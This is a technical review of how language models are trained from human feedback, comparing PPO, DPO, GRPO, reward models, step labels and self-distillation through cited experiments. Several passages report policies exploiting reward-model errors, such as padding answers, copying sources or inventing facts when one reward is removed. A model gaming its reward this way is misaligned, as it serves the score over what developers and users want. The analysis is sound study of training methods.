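Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model gains up to about 3 bits per token late in pretraining, when it learns to predict text. A pass-or-fail reward after 10,000 tokens supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, and only if the model succeeds half the time. With a success rate of 1%, the average falls from 1 bit per attempt to 0.08. The essay notes that these figures are upper limits, that some bits are worth more than others, and that graded rewards could supply more. A reward given as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but a model might be able to use only a few of them.

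*sft v rl* (2025) collects replies from other researchers. Rishabh Agarwal objects that confirming a one-in-a-million success should change a model more than confirming a common one. The rare success does carry more information, about 20 bits compared with 3.3 for a one-in-ten success. But the model needs a million attempts on average to get one, so the average per attempt is only about 0.00002 bits. Susan Zhang objects that the limit comes from using one binary reward per response, and that intermediate rewards would let the information grow with the response's length. Thinking Machines likewise says the limit is not fundamental to reinforcement learning, since an algorithm that also learned to predict its observations could extract more information from each episode.

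The most direct reply is that the number of bits is a poor measure of progress. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Millidge, 2026) observes that reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps. Millidge suggests that its few bits all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in text prediction concern wording that makes no difference to it. As evidence, he notes that supervised training on a model's own successful responses works less well than policy gradients, even though it supplies a loss on every token. He calls the explanation speculative. He also accepts that bits remain scarce when a model has to change a lot, so reinforcement learning can sharpen a skill that the base model nearly has but could not teach a model language from scratch.

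In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that fits this account. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems, updating only a handful of parameters. Its accuracy before training was 76%.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

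The 13 parameters occupy 208 bits. The model received at most 90,000 bits of reward over three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, and needed to store only a tiny fraction of those bits. Morris and colleagues explain that features relevant to success vary with the reward and accumulate over many samples, while irrelevant ones cancel out. A demonstration has no reward to separate the two, so supervised training has to store its incidental wording too. The result may depend heavily on what Qwen already knew, since the team notes that its pretraining may have included similar problems.

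Millidge's argument assumes that the reward measures exactly what developers want. This is reasonable when answers are checked for correctness, but less so for preference scores. If a reward model overrates length, some of the bits it supplies train the language model to write longer answers than developers want.

### Human labels and generated responses

The bit-counting argument concerns generated responses, but the scarce resource in RLHF is usually human judgement. PPO's reward model and DPO can train on the same pairs with the same loss, and each label supplies at most one bit to either. DPO has a loss on every token, as in supervised learning, but this gives it no extra information about preferences, because once the two responses and the current policy are known, there are only two possible updates, one for each label. A comparison of two 120-token summaries therefore yields at most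 one bit for 240 tokens.

InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would have held only about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, even if each had covered nine responses and held the maximum of 18.5 bits.

PPO can then collect far more scores than there are labels. Suppose the policy writes ten responses to each of 31,000 prompts, and the reward model's scores fall into 16 distinguishable levels. The scores supply up to 1.24 million bits, twice the maximum in the human rankings. But the data-processing inequality applies here too. The reward model learned about the labellers' preferences only from their labels, so its scores cannot contain more information about those preferences than the labels do, however many scores PPO collects.

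The extra bits describe the reward model, including how it rates responses that no labeller saw. They can still be useful. The labels may imply that a new summary with a wrong figure is bad, but a network has to infer this, and a reward model can do so for each response the policy writes. DPO has to generalise from its fixed pairs without a reward model to score new responses. The scores also reflect what the reward model learned from ordinary text before it saw any labels. DPO's network usually starts with similar knowledge, although experiments by Razin and colleagues showed that the two kinds of model can generalise differently from the same pairs.

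More scores from the reward model also train the policy further on that model's mistakes. If labellers rarely noticed wrong figures, the reward model may not penalise responses that contain them, and a million more scores would not reveal the problem. New human judgements could reveal it, and if people compare responses from the current policy, their labels also add information about the kinds of responses it now produces. Developers can use these labels to update a reward model or to continue training with DPO.

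## How fast PPO and DPO train in practice

Theoretical bounds on data leave open how PPO and DPO compare in an actual training run. Researchers use "convergence speed" for at least four quantities:

- Human labels: how many comparisons people must make before the model reaches a given quality.
- Gradient steps: how many updates to the policy it takes to get there.
- Computing time: how many hours the hardware runs, including the time spent writing responses and searching for settings that work.
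- Final quality: the level at which further training stops helping.

DPO takes much less computation than PPO, but PPO can get slightly more out of the same number of labels. The Allen Institute for AI tried both methods for *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (servers with several processors each) and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many node-hours. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's, but the team had not tuned PPO for this test and thought that more tuning or computation might raise its score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on the same labels, and PPO's models scored 0.7 points higher on average. Gradient steps are harder to compare, because a PPO step needs newly written responses and a DPO step reuses stored ones.

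### What slows PPO

Much of PPO's extra training time goes to generating responses. To generate 500 tokens, the policy has to run 500 times in sequence, since each token depends on the ones before it. DPO trains on responses that already exist, so the network can process all 500 tokens at once.

PPO also needs more memory than DPO. In a common set-up, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, and a frozen model takes 2. If each model has 8 billion parameters, PPO needs 256 gigabytes for its policy and critic and 32 for its reward and reference models, or 288 in total. DPO needs half that, 144 gigabytes, for its policy and reference model. These figures leave out the memory for the text being processed.

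PPO can also learn slowly when the reward model gives all the responses to a prompt nearly the same score. If eight summaries of the bridge report score between 1.19 and 1.21, every score is close to the baseline, so each token gets a credit near zero and the policy hardly changes. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would scale up these credits, but also any noise in the scores.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this problem using the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the policy's mean reward for that prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

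(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The theorem applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so the slowdown would occur even without sampling noise.

A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still cause this slowdown. Suppose the policy writes four summaries equally often, with true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model scores them 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 and 0. The order is correct, but the variance is a million times smaller than with the true rewards, and the minimum time is 100 times longer. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. The problem is harder to fix when most of the range of a reward model's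 scores is taken up by responses the policy almost never writes.

They tested the theory by training Pythia 2.8B with RLOO, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. They trained other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset, all labelled by ArmoRM. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but put the scores closer together.

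| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

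The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. In longer runs, the learned rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited their mistakes. The reward that improves the policy fastest at first may therefore lead to a worse final result.

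After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a few reward models, one of which was built to have low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful. In another experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

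Better credit assignment can't remove this obstacle, because shaping changes neither the exact advantages nor the exact policy gradient. If a policy's usual responses all get similar scores, its objective is nearly flat however developers divide the score among tokens. A reward model that gives those responses more varied scores helps. In this experiment, training the reward model on the policy's own responses instead of the dataset's doubled the variance of its scores.

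### What slows DPO

DPO with a fixed set of labels is less sensitive to small differences in score. If a reward model scores two responses 0.003 and 0.002 and labels the first as preferred, the pair starts with the same weight, 0.5, as any other pair. DPO can learn from it quickly, but it gives a trivial difference as much initial weight as a large one.

The weight then shrinks as training fits the pair. If all labels for a pair agree and each update increases the margin m in proportion to the pair's weight, the margin grows only logarithmically with the number of updates. Moving it from 4 to 5 takes about 35 times as many updates as moving it from 0 to 1. This is partly desirable because it leaves more of each update for pairs that the policy still gets wrong. But the weight can also shrink while the policy still favours the rejected response, as Yang and colleagues warn.

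Fixed pairs also become outdated as the policy changes. After learning from the pairs to avoid muddled openings, the policy may write clear summaries with a new kind of mistake that no pair contains. PPO's reward model scores the new summaries as soon as the policy writes them, although its scores may not reflect the new mistake.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example of how DPO can favour a response missing from its fixed training pairs. The reference model can write two responses but never a third, and the only training pair prefers the first response to the second. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises DPO's loss, because it never writes the second. PPO would avoid this policy because the KL penalty would be infinite. Real networks never assign a probability of exactly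 zero, but a milder version appeared in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the training pairs. PPO's reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty kept the policy from exploiting this.

### How many steps DPO needs in theory

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) proved in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* how the choice of response pairs affects the number of gradient steps. They define the error for any two responses as the true reward difference minus the implicit reward difference. They assume that each response has its own adjustable parameter, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that every update uses the exact gradient.

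If training samples pairs uniformly from all possible responses, every error is at most 0.588^T after T steps. This bound shrinks by the same factor at each step, which is called linear convergence. Shi and colleagues also propose a mixed sampler that combines uniform pairs with pairs that tend to contain one response that training has made more probable and one that it has made less probable. With this sampler, the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1). This is quadratic convergence, in which the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step.

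| Guaranteed error | Steps with uniform pairs | Steps with mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 14 | 4 |
| Below 0.000001 | 27 | 5 |

The difference comes from the logistic function. Near the solution, a pair's contribution to the gradient is its error times the slope of σ at the true reward difference. The slope is 0.25 for a difference of 0 but 0.20 for a difference of 1, so equal errors shrink at different rates. The mixed sampler compensates by choosing pairs with larger differences more often, about 27% more often for a difference of 1 than for 0. With the right step size, this removes the part of the error that would shrink linearly and leaves only a term proportional to the squared error. Shi and colleagues also used an example with three responses to prove that uniform sampling can't generally match this.

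Real training is far from these conditions, since nobody can calculate an exact gradient over every possible pair of responses. When the gradient is noisy, the paper guarantees only that the mixed sampler's typical error falls to at most 14 times the noise level. The theorem also doesn't explain why fresh data might help, because in this framework ordinary DPO and DPO trained on the current policy's responses both count as uniform sampling, though over different sets of responses.

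Another result in the paper does give a reason to use fresh data. The gap between the current policy and the best one is at most the average error over pairs that contain one response from each. Errors on responses that neither policy would produce therefore don't add to this bound, and training on pairs from an outdated model may go toward correcting those errors.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO in 2024, when DPO led many academic benchmarks but the best-known products used PPO. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The table shows results for dialogue and safety with Llama 2 7B, and for competitive programming with Code Llama 34B. It reports helpfulness relative to a model released with the safety dataset.

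| Method | Dialogue reward | Safe responses | Helpfulness | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 22.4% |

PPO had a moderate lead in dialogue. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. The programming result is more dramatic but less relevant to human preferences, because PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases. The model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset ended up writing meaningless code.

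DPO's results depended heavily on how well the starting model matched the data. When the starting model was trained on a general instruction dataset, DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model first on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses brought it to 80.8%, and removing pairs with two safe ones brought it to 95.8% but made the responses less helpful.

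PPO was sensitive to its settings. On introductory programming problems, the fine-tuned model solved 38.6%, and PPO with a batch size of 64 reduced this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages restored it to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. The same changes barely affected the dialogue reward, which rose from 0.706 to 0.718. A comparison of single runs leaves out the compute spent on failed runs by a team that has to find such settings itself.

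Ivison and colleagues ran a broader test, training Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with each method on five preference datasets of up to 60,908 pairs. PPO had the higher average over 11 benchmarks on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Averaged over the datasets, it led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The safety lead came almost entirely from one dataset of volunteers' votes, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3, both far below the starting model's 91.8. PPO's models were more likely to write out intermediate steps, which may explain their lead in reasoning.

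The choice of preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets, a spread nine times as large as PPO's average lead over DPO. A team with a limited budget might therefore gain more from better labels than from replacing DPO with PPO.

### Fresh responses, reward models and credit assignment

Unlike standard DPO, PPO trains on responses generated during training, uses an explicit reward model and can give different tokens different credit. Researchers have to change these one at a time to find out which produces PPO's lead.

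DPO can also use responses written during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varies s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. In a run of 1,000 updates with s = 100, ten successive versions of the policy supply the data. With s = 1, the latest policy writes every response and DPO is fully online. Set-ups between this and offline DPO are called semi-online. Lowering s reduces DPO's advantage in computing time, because the policy has to write responses during training, but it needn't require more human labels if a reward model supplies the comparisons.

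Shi and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of fresh responses by training every version with the DPO loss for three rounds and labeling all the pairs with the same reward model. The table shows how often that reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than the reference model's on test prompts from two datasets.

| Source of DPO's responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
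| Reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Responses from the current policy raised the win rate by 5.0 and 4.5 points. Better credit assignment can't explain these gains, because DPO gives all tokens of a response the same weight in every version. But the labelling model was also the judge, so the win rates measure how well each version matched that model's preferences, which might differ from people's.

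The dialogue results from Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Iterative DPO closed 63% of the reward gap between DPO and PPO, through some combination of fresh responses and the reward model's labels. It closed none of the helpfulness gap on the safety dataset. Credit assignment could explain part of the remaining difference, but so could refreshing the responses less often or the different way PPO uses scores. Token-specific credit is probably not the main cause of PPO's lead on short responses, since REINFORCE did slightly better without it in the *Back to Basics* experiments.

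The reward model's contribution is less clear. When Ivison and colleagues increased its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters, the PPO-trained model's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The larger reward model was clearly better at picking the best of 16 responses, but evidently little of that improvement carried over to the policy trained with PPO.

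Theory suggests that an explicit reward model can save labels. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo et al., 2026) summarises work by Shi et al. (2025) showing that RLHF, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on what the models can represent and how much data they have. Learning a reward first needs less data when the reward is simpler than the best policy. For example, a reward model may easily learn to penalise figures that contradict the report, while a policy has to produce the right figure for every new report. If the reward model can't represent what people want, learning the policy directly can be better. The clearest differences between the methods come from artificial constructions, so they don't show which case is typical.

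DDO-RM reports a small test without fresh responses. For each prompt, the method uses a reward model's scores to shift probability between the two responses already in the dataset. A 410-million-parameter model trained this way ranked 56.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. Both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the test didn't measure the quality of new text.

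The most direct evidence that credit assignment affects speed comes from Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which gives PPO token-level rewards from a DPO model. *DPO Meets PPO* compares RTO and PPO on AlpacaEval 2 after training each on fractions of the same dataset. RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data and kept improving as more was added, while PPO levelled off early. This saves human labels only if the DPO model behind the token rewards was also trained on just that eighth. If it had already seen all the pairs, RTO needed fewer prompts during PPO but just as many labels. RTO also used a different critic and learning rate, which may explain part of the gain.

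Even taken at face value, an eightfold saving is far smaller than the exponential gap in the same paper's theoretical example, and closer to the reduction in updates that VinePPO achieved on mathematics problems. For ordinary preference data, the evidence suggests that online training's advantage over fixed pairs comes more from fresh responses than from credit assignment, which affects how quickly PPO makes use of those responses. No experiment here varies both factors while holding the reward model and the amount of compute fixed, so how much each contributes remains uncertain.

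Published training recipes reflect this difference in compute. Tülu 3 used DPO for most of its preference tuning because repeated experiments with a reward model and PPO took more compute, and it used PPO mainly for verifiable rewards. Llama 3 also used DPO, while DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO to train on preferences in its final stage. Developers who already have the systems to generate and score responses for reasoning tasks need fewer additional resources to train on preferences online.

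## Asking people for more than one number

Better algorithms can extract more information from preference labels, but they can't recover what the labellers never recorded. The labeller who rejected the bridge summary knew that the cost was wrong, and developers could have asked for that reason as well as the choice. Researchers have tried asking labellers to mark passages, judge single steps, score each quality separately, or write comments. Each kind of feedback recovers a different part of the lost information and needs its own method for turning it into a training signal.

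### Marking the faulty passage

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had workers check answers to factual questions against source passages, mark every faulty stretch of text, and name the type of fault. The types were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable facts; and missing information, which workers recorded for the answer as a whole. These labels show where a fault is and much of the reason for the judgement.

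Workers often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentence or clause contained it. The team therefore attached its rewards to these larger units. One reward model scores the relevance of each clause, and another scores the factual accuracy of each sentence. Both output +1 for no error and −1 for an error. A third scores the completeness of the whole answer. PPO receives each reward at the last token of the clause, sentence or answer being scored, with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

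In the bridge summary, each of the four correct sentences would score 0.5 for its facts, and the sentence with the false figure would score −0.5. PPO would no longer have to infer which sentence was wrong, but it would still have to infer which word was wrong.

The workers also wrote a corrected version of each answer. The correction and the original answer would form a useful preference pair for DPO, like the edited pairs of Jiang and colleagues, though Wu and colleagues did not train with DPO.

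For comparison, the same workers gave ordinary preferences among four answers to each question, which yields six pairs. Either task took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65 per question, so the experiment compares the two kinds of feedback at equal cost. About $4,600 covered 2,800 questions, giving either 2,800 marked answers or up to 16,800 comparisons. The table shows the resulting policies' scores from the reward models for the three types of fault. All the policies are based on T5-large, a small model by current standards.

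| Training | Clauses rated relevant | Sentences rated factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| PPO with preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| PPO with marked passages | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

These ratings are biased towards the last row, because PPO trained that policy on the same three reward models. Human evaluators also found fewer errors of both kinds in its answers. In a sample of 200, they judged its answer more complete than the preference-trained model's 39 times and less complete 19 times. They judged its answer better overall 61 times and worse 49 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is still a respectable result for training on marked passages, since the other policy had trained directly on judgements of overall quality.

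Some of the gain may come from the timing of the rewards. In a separate experiment on toxic language, the team used an existing classifier, with no new labels, to reward each sentence for the change it made to the toxicity score. This method, called reward redistribution, cut the toxicity score to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a single reward at the end. But the marks probably improved the reward models too. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of test pairs correctly, while the model trained on overall preferences ranked 57.2% correctly.

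### Separate scores and rubrics

Using several reward models also separates the qualities that a preference label merges. Developers must still combine the scores before PPO can rank two answers, so they have to decide how much irrelevance to accept in exchange for completeness. Labellers who give an overall preference make the same decision, but nobody can see or adjust it afterwards. Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 without collecting new labels. The answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences rated factual fell from 86% to 76%.

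Separate labels can matter for safety as well, as the jailbreak tests by Siththaranjan and colleagues showed.

Marks of +1 and −1 do not record how serious a fault is. A date that is off by a day gets the same −1 as a tenfold error in a dose. A rubric can record the difference. It is a list of criteria, often with points attached, that a language model uses to score each response. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics as a simplified form of earlier attempts to turn verbal feedback into rewards.

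A rubric for the bridge report might give five points for the right cost, two for the reason for the repair and one for a clear opening. Its author decides once how much each quality matters, and the judging model applies those weights to every response. The difficulty is writing a good list for each kind of task, since a quality the author forgets earns no points. The points are usually added into one total, which PPO or GRPO can use like any other score. Adding them again loses the location of the fault, unless the judging model also reports which sentence failed each criterion. DPO can use the totals only to decide which of two responses is better.

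### Labels for each step of a solution

Mathematics suits detailed labels because a solution divides naturally into steps that are right or wrong. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the team used the labels only up to the first mistake. They argue that recording where this mistake is takes little extra work, because a person checking a solution without an answer key has to look for mistakes anyway.

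The OpenAI team trained a version of GPT-4 as a process reward model, which predicts the probability that each step of a solution is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.16. When this model picked the best of many attempts at each problem, it chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had different training data, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label the data. Training on step labels gave better results than training on final answers at every dataset size.

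Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions. PPO could use them as rewards at the end of each step, but a correct step does not always deserve credit, an issue the experiment did not address. For example, "Let the numerator be x" is correct but may not change the chance of solving the problem. Zhang, whose survey covers work up to July 2026, therefore treats process reward models and AI judges only as proxies for credit until someone has calibrated them against actual continuations. VinePPO's sampled continuations make human step labels unnecessary when a program can check the answer, but they are less useful for summaries, where the final score also depends on human judgement.

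### From written criticism to token probabilities

A comment such as "The cost was 4 million, not 40" shows where the error is and why it is wrong, and a labeller can add how much it matters, but training needs numbers rather than text.

One solution is to convert the comment into a score for each token. In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes a critique of each response and uses it to list good and bad phrases. A smaller model learns to do the same, and PPO then uses a reward of +1 for each token in a good phrase, −1 for each token in a bad phrase and 0 for all others. *Text2Grad* reports better results than PPO with a single score on summaries, code and question answering. However, the conversion loses a lot of information. The smaller model found 71% of the bad tokens in code but only 43% in summaries and 22% in general answers. The total penalty also depends on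 the length of the phrase, so a clumsy phrase of ten tokens gets ten times the penalty of a false "40".

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, leave the translation to the policy itself. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), works as follows:

1. The policy writes a response y to the prompt x as usual.
2. A person, program or other model supplies feedback f on that response.
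3. The software adds f to the prompt and runs the same model over the same response, without generating a new one. This gives the probability that each token would have had if the model had seen the feedback first.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with it.

The model that sees the feedback is called the self-teacher. Each token's credit is the change in its log probability:

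credit of yₜ = log π(yₜ | x, f, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the policy gives "4" and "40" a probability of 0.5 each when it reaches the cost of the repair. With the labeller's comment in the prompt, the probabilities become 0.97 and 0.02. The credit is +0.66 for "4" and −3.2 for "40", while words that the comment doesn't affect get about 0. The method can credit "4" even though the response didn't contain it, because the network computes a probability for every possible next token.

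This credit has the same form as DPO's token scores, with the self-teacher in place of the trained policy. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, SDPO's update would point in the same direction as the policy gradient if the self-teacher were the best policy under a KL penalty. But a model that has read a comment is not necessarily that policy. The size of the credit also depends on how much the comment changes the model's prediction, which may have little to do with how serious the fault is.

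### Tests of self-distillation

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on programming problems, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the self-teacher was given that too. SDPO raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated solutions. To separate the benefit of better information from that of better credit assignment, the team also tried giving every token in a response the average of that response's credits. This version beat GRPO but did worse than the one with separate credits, so better information and better credit assignment both seemed to help.

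In October 2026, Adhinarta and colleagues showed that these gains did not extend to new problems. The original experiment had held back some of the tests for each problem but trained on all the problems. The new study split the problems themselves into two halves. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 updates.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
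|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO had mostly learned solutions to particular problems. The researchers also trained a model on one subject, such as chemistry, and tested it on others. In four of five cases, SDPO lowered accuracy in the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO left it almost unchanged or raised it slightly.

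The content of the feedback may explain part of this failure. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) took wrong solutions with known errors and measured how the probabilities changed just after the first error. They compared this with the changes after correct sentences in the same solution, and expressed the difference in standard deviations of those changes. A useful self-teacher should change the probabilities strongly at the error (a positive number in the first column below) and make the wrong tokens less probable (a negative number in the second). The ranges cover Qwen3-1.7B's results on three sets of logic and mathematics problems.

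| Information added to the prompt | Reaction at the error | Change for the wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 to +0.14 | −0.14 to +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 to +0.99 | −0.90 to −0.54 |
| Critique by the model itself | +0.16 to +0.25 | −0.14 to −0.07 |

GPT-5.2 had seen the same correct solution as the self-teacher, so its critique added the result of a search for the error, which the self-teacher had not carried out. Finding an error means comparing two texts step by step, and the model doesn't do this when it only computes probabilities for an existing response. Each critique quoted the faulty sentence and explained the fault. Maniparambil and colleagues found that the quotation mainly helped the self-teacher locate the error, and the explanation mainly helped it lower the probability of the wrong tokens.

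A review of the field, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), reaches a similar view. It lists error-aligned critiques and feedback from running code as helpful, and full solutions as harmful to models that reason at length before answering. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) traces such harm to the loss of expressions of uncertainty. A model that has seen the answer is less likely to write "wait" or "perhaps", so training the policy on that model's probabilities makes the policy less likely to stop and check its work.

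Text feedback can also help without assigning separate credit to each token. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let a model revise its answer after reading a critique, then trained it to produce the revision from the original prompt alone. The credit for a revision is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts, and every token in it gets that same credit. If one first attempt in eight is correct, every token of a correct revision gets 7/8. In another version, the model learns to predict the critique as an extra task.

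| Test | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing (score out of 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Learning from revisions worked less well when the researchers replaced the critique with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect, so the content of the criticism mattered. But the critic had 235 billion parameters and the learner 8 billion, so some of the gain may have come from knowledge passed from the larger model to the smaller one. DPO can also use revisions. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work that used responses from before and after feedback as preference pairs.

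### Comments from real users

Most of this criticism came from programs or models. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead used the replies that chatbot users send when an answer is wrong or badly written. They applied SDPO to 14,000 real conversations, with the user's next message as the feedback. For example, if a user asks for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" get strongly negative credit. If the user changes the subject, nearly all credits are close to zero.

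Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. These gains are small, but the feedback cost nothing to collect. The conversations came from about 3% of a larger dataset, selected because the users' replies contained feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose only to 50.7%, and the score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, but its score on those difficult prompts also fell.

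Unlike hired labellers, some users may want answers that developers have good reason to prevent. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated replies, and that SDPO by itself cannot distinguish these replies from honest corrections.

### Cost and reliability

Detailed labels need not be slower or less consistent than comparisons. In the question-answering study, workers agreed more often about each type of fault than about which of two answers was better, probably because the faults had concrete definitions. But someone has to write those definitions for every new kind of task, and a preference question needs much less preparation.

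People can still mark the wrong passage. If the bridge summary repeated the false figure in its last sentence, a hurried worker might mark only the repetition. Labelling whole sentences hides small disagreements about boundaries but not mistakes of this kind. With potential-based shaping, as in the shaping variant of RTO, developers can let an overall judgement set the total reward and use the marks only to distribute it. Misplaced marks then slow learning without changing which policy is best, but correct marks can no longer make up for a poor overall judgement. In Wu and colleagues' method, the marks determine the total, so misplaced marks can change which policy is best.

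Richer rewards also give a policy more to exploit. Under the weights in that study, every extra sentence that the reward models accept adds at least 0.8 to the total, so a policy can raise its score by padding. The factual reward model was right about 78% of sentences and the relevance model about 70% of clauses, so the policy has many errors to exploit. But combining several imperfect rewards can also make each one harder to exploit, as it seems to have done with the three in this study. When the team removed the relevance reward, the answers became about 75% longer and copied large parts of the source passages. Without the factual reward, they became short and direct but contained many invented facts.

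The evidence on whether detail is worth more than additional comparisons comes mostly from that one study, which held the cost equal and found clear gains on specific faults but an uncertain gain on overall quality. None of the experiments with written criticism tests paid human comments against comparisons bought for the same money. Choosing what to label may save as much as changing the type of label. Lightman and colleagues estimated that step labels were 2.6 times as data-efficient when labelling concentrated on wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had scored highly. A team that collects only comparisons could try the same approach by showing its labellers the responses that its reward model is most likely to have scored wrongly.

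## What a scalar reward lets an overseer understand

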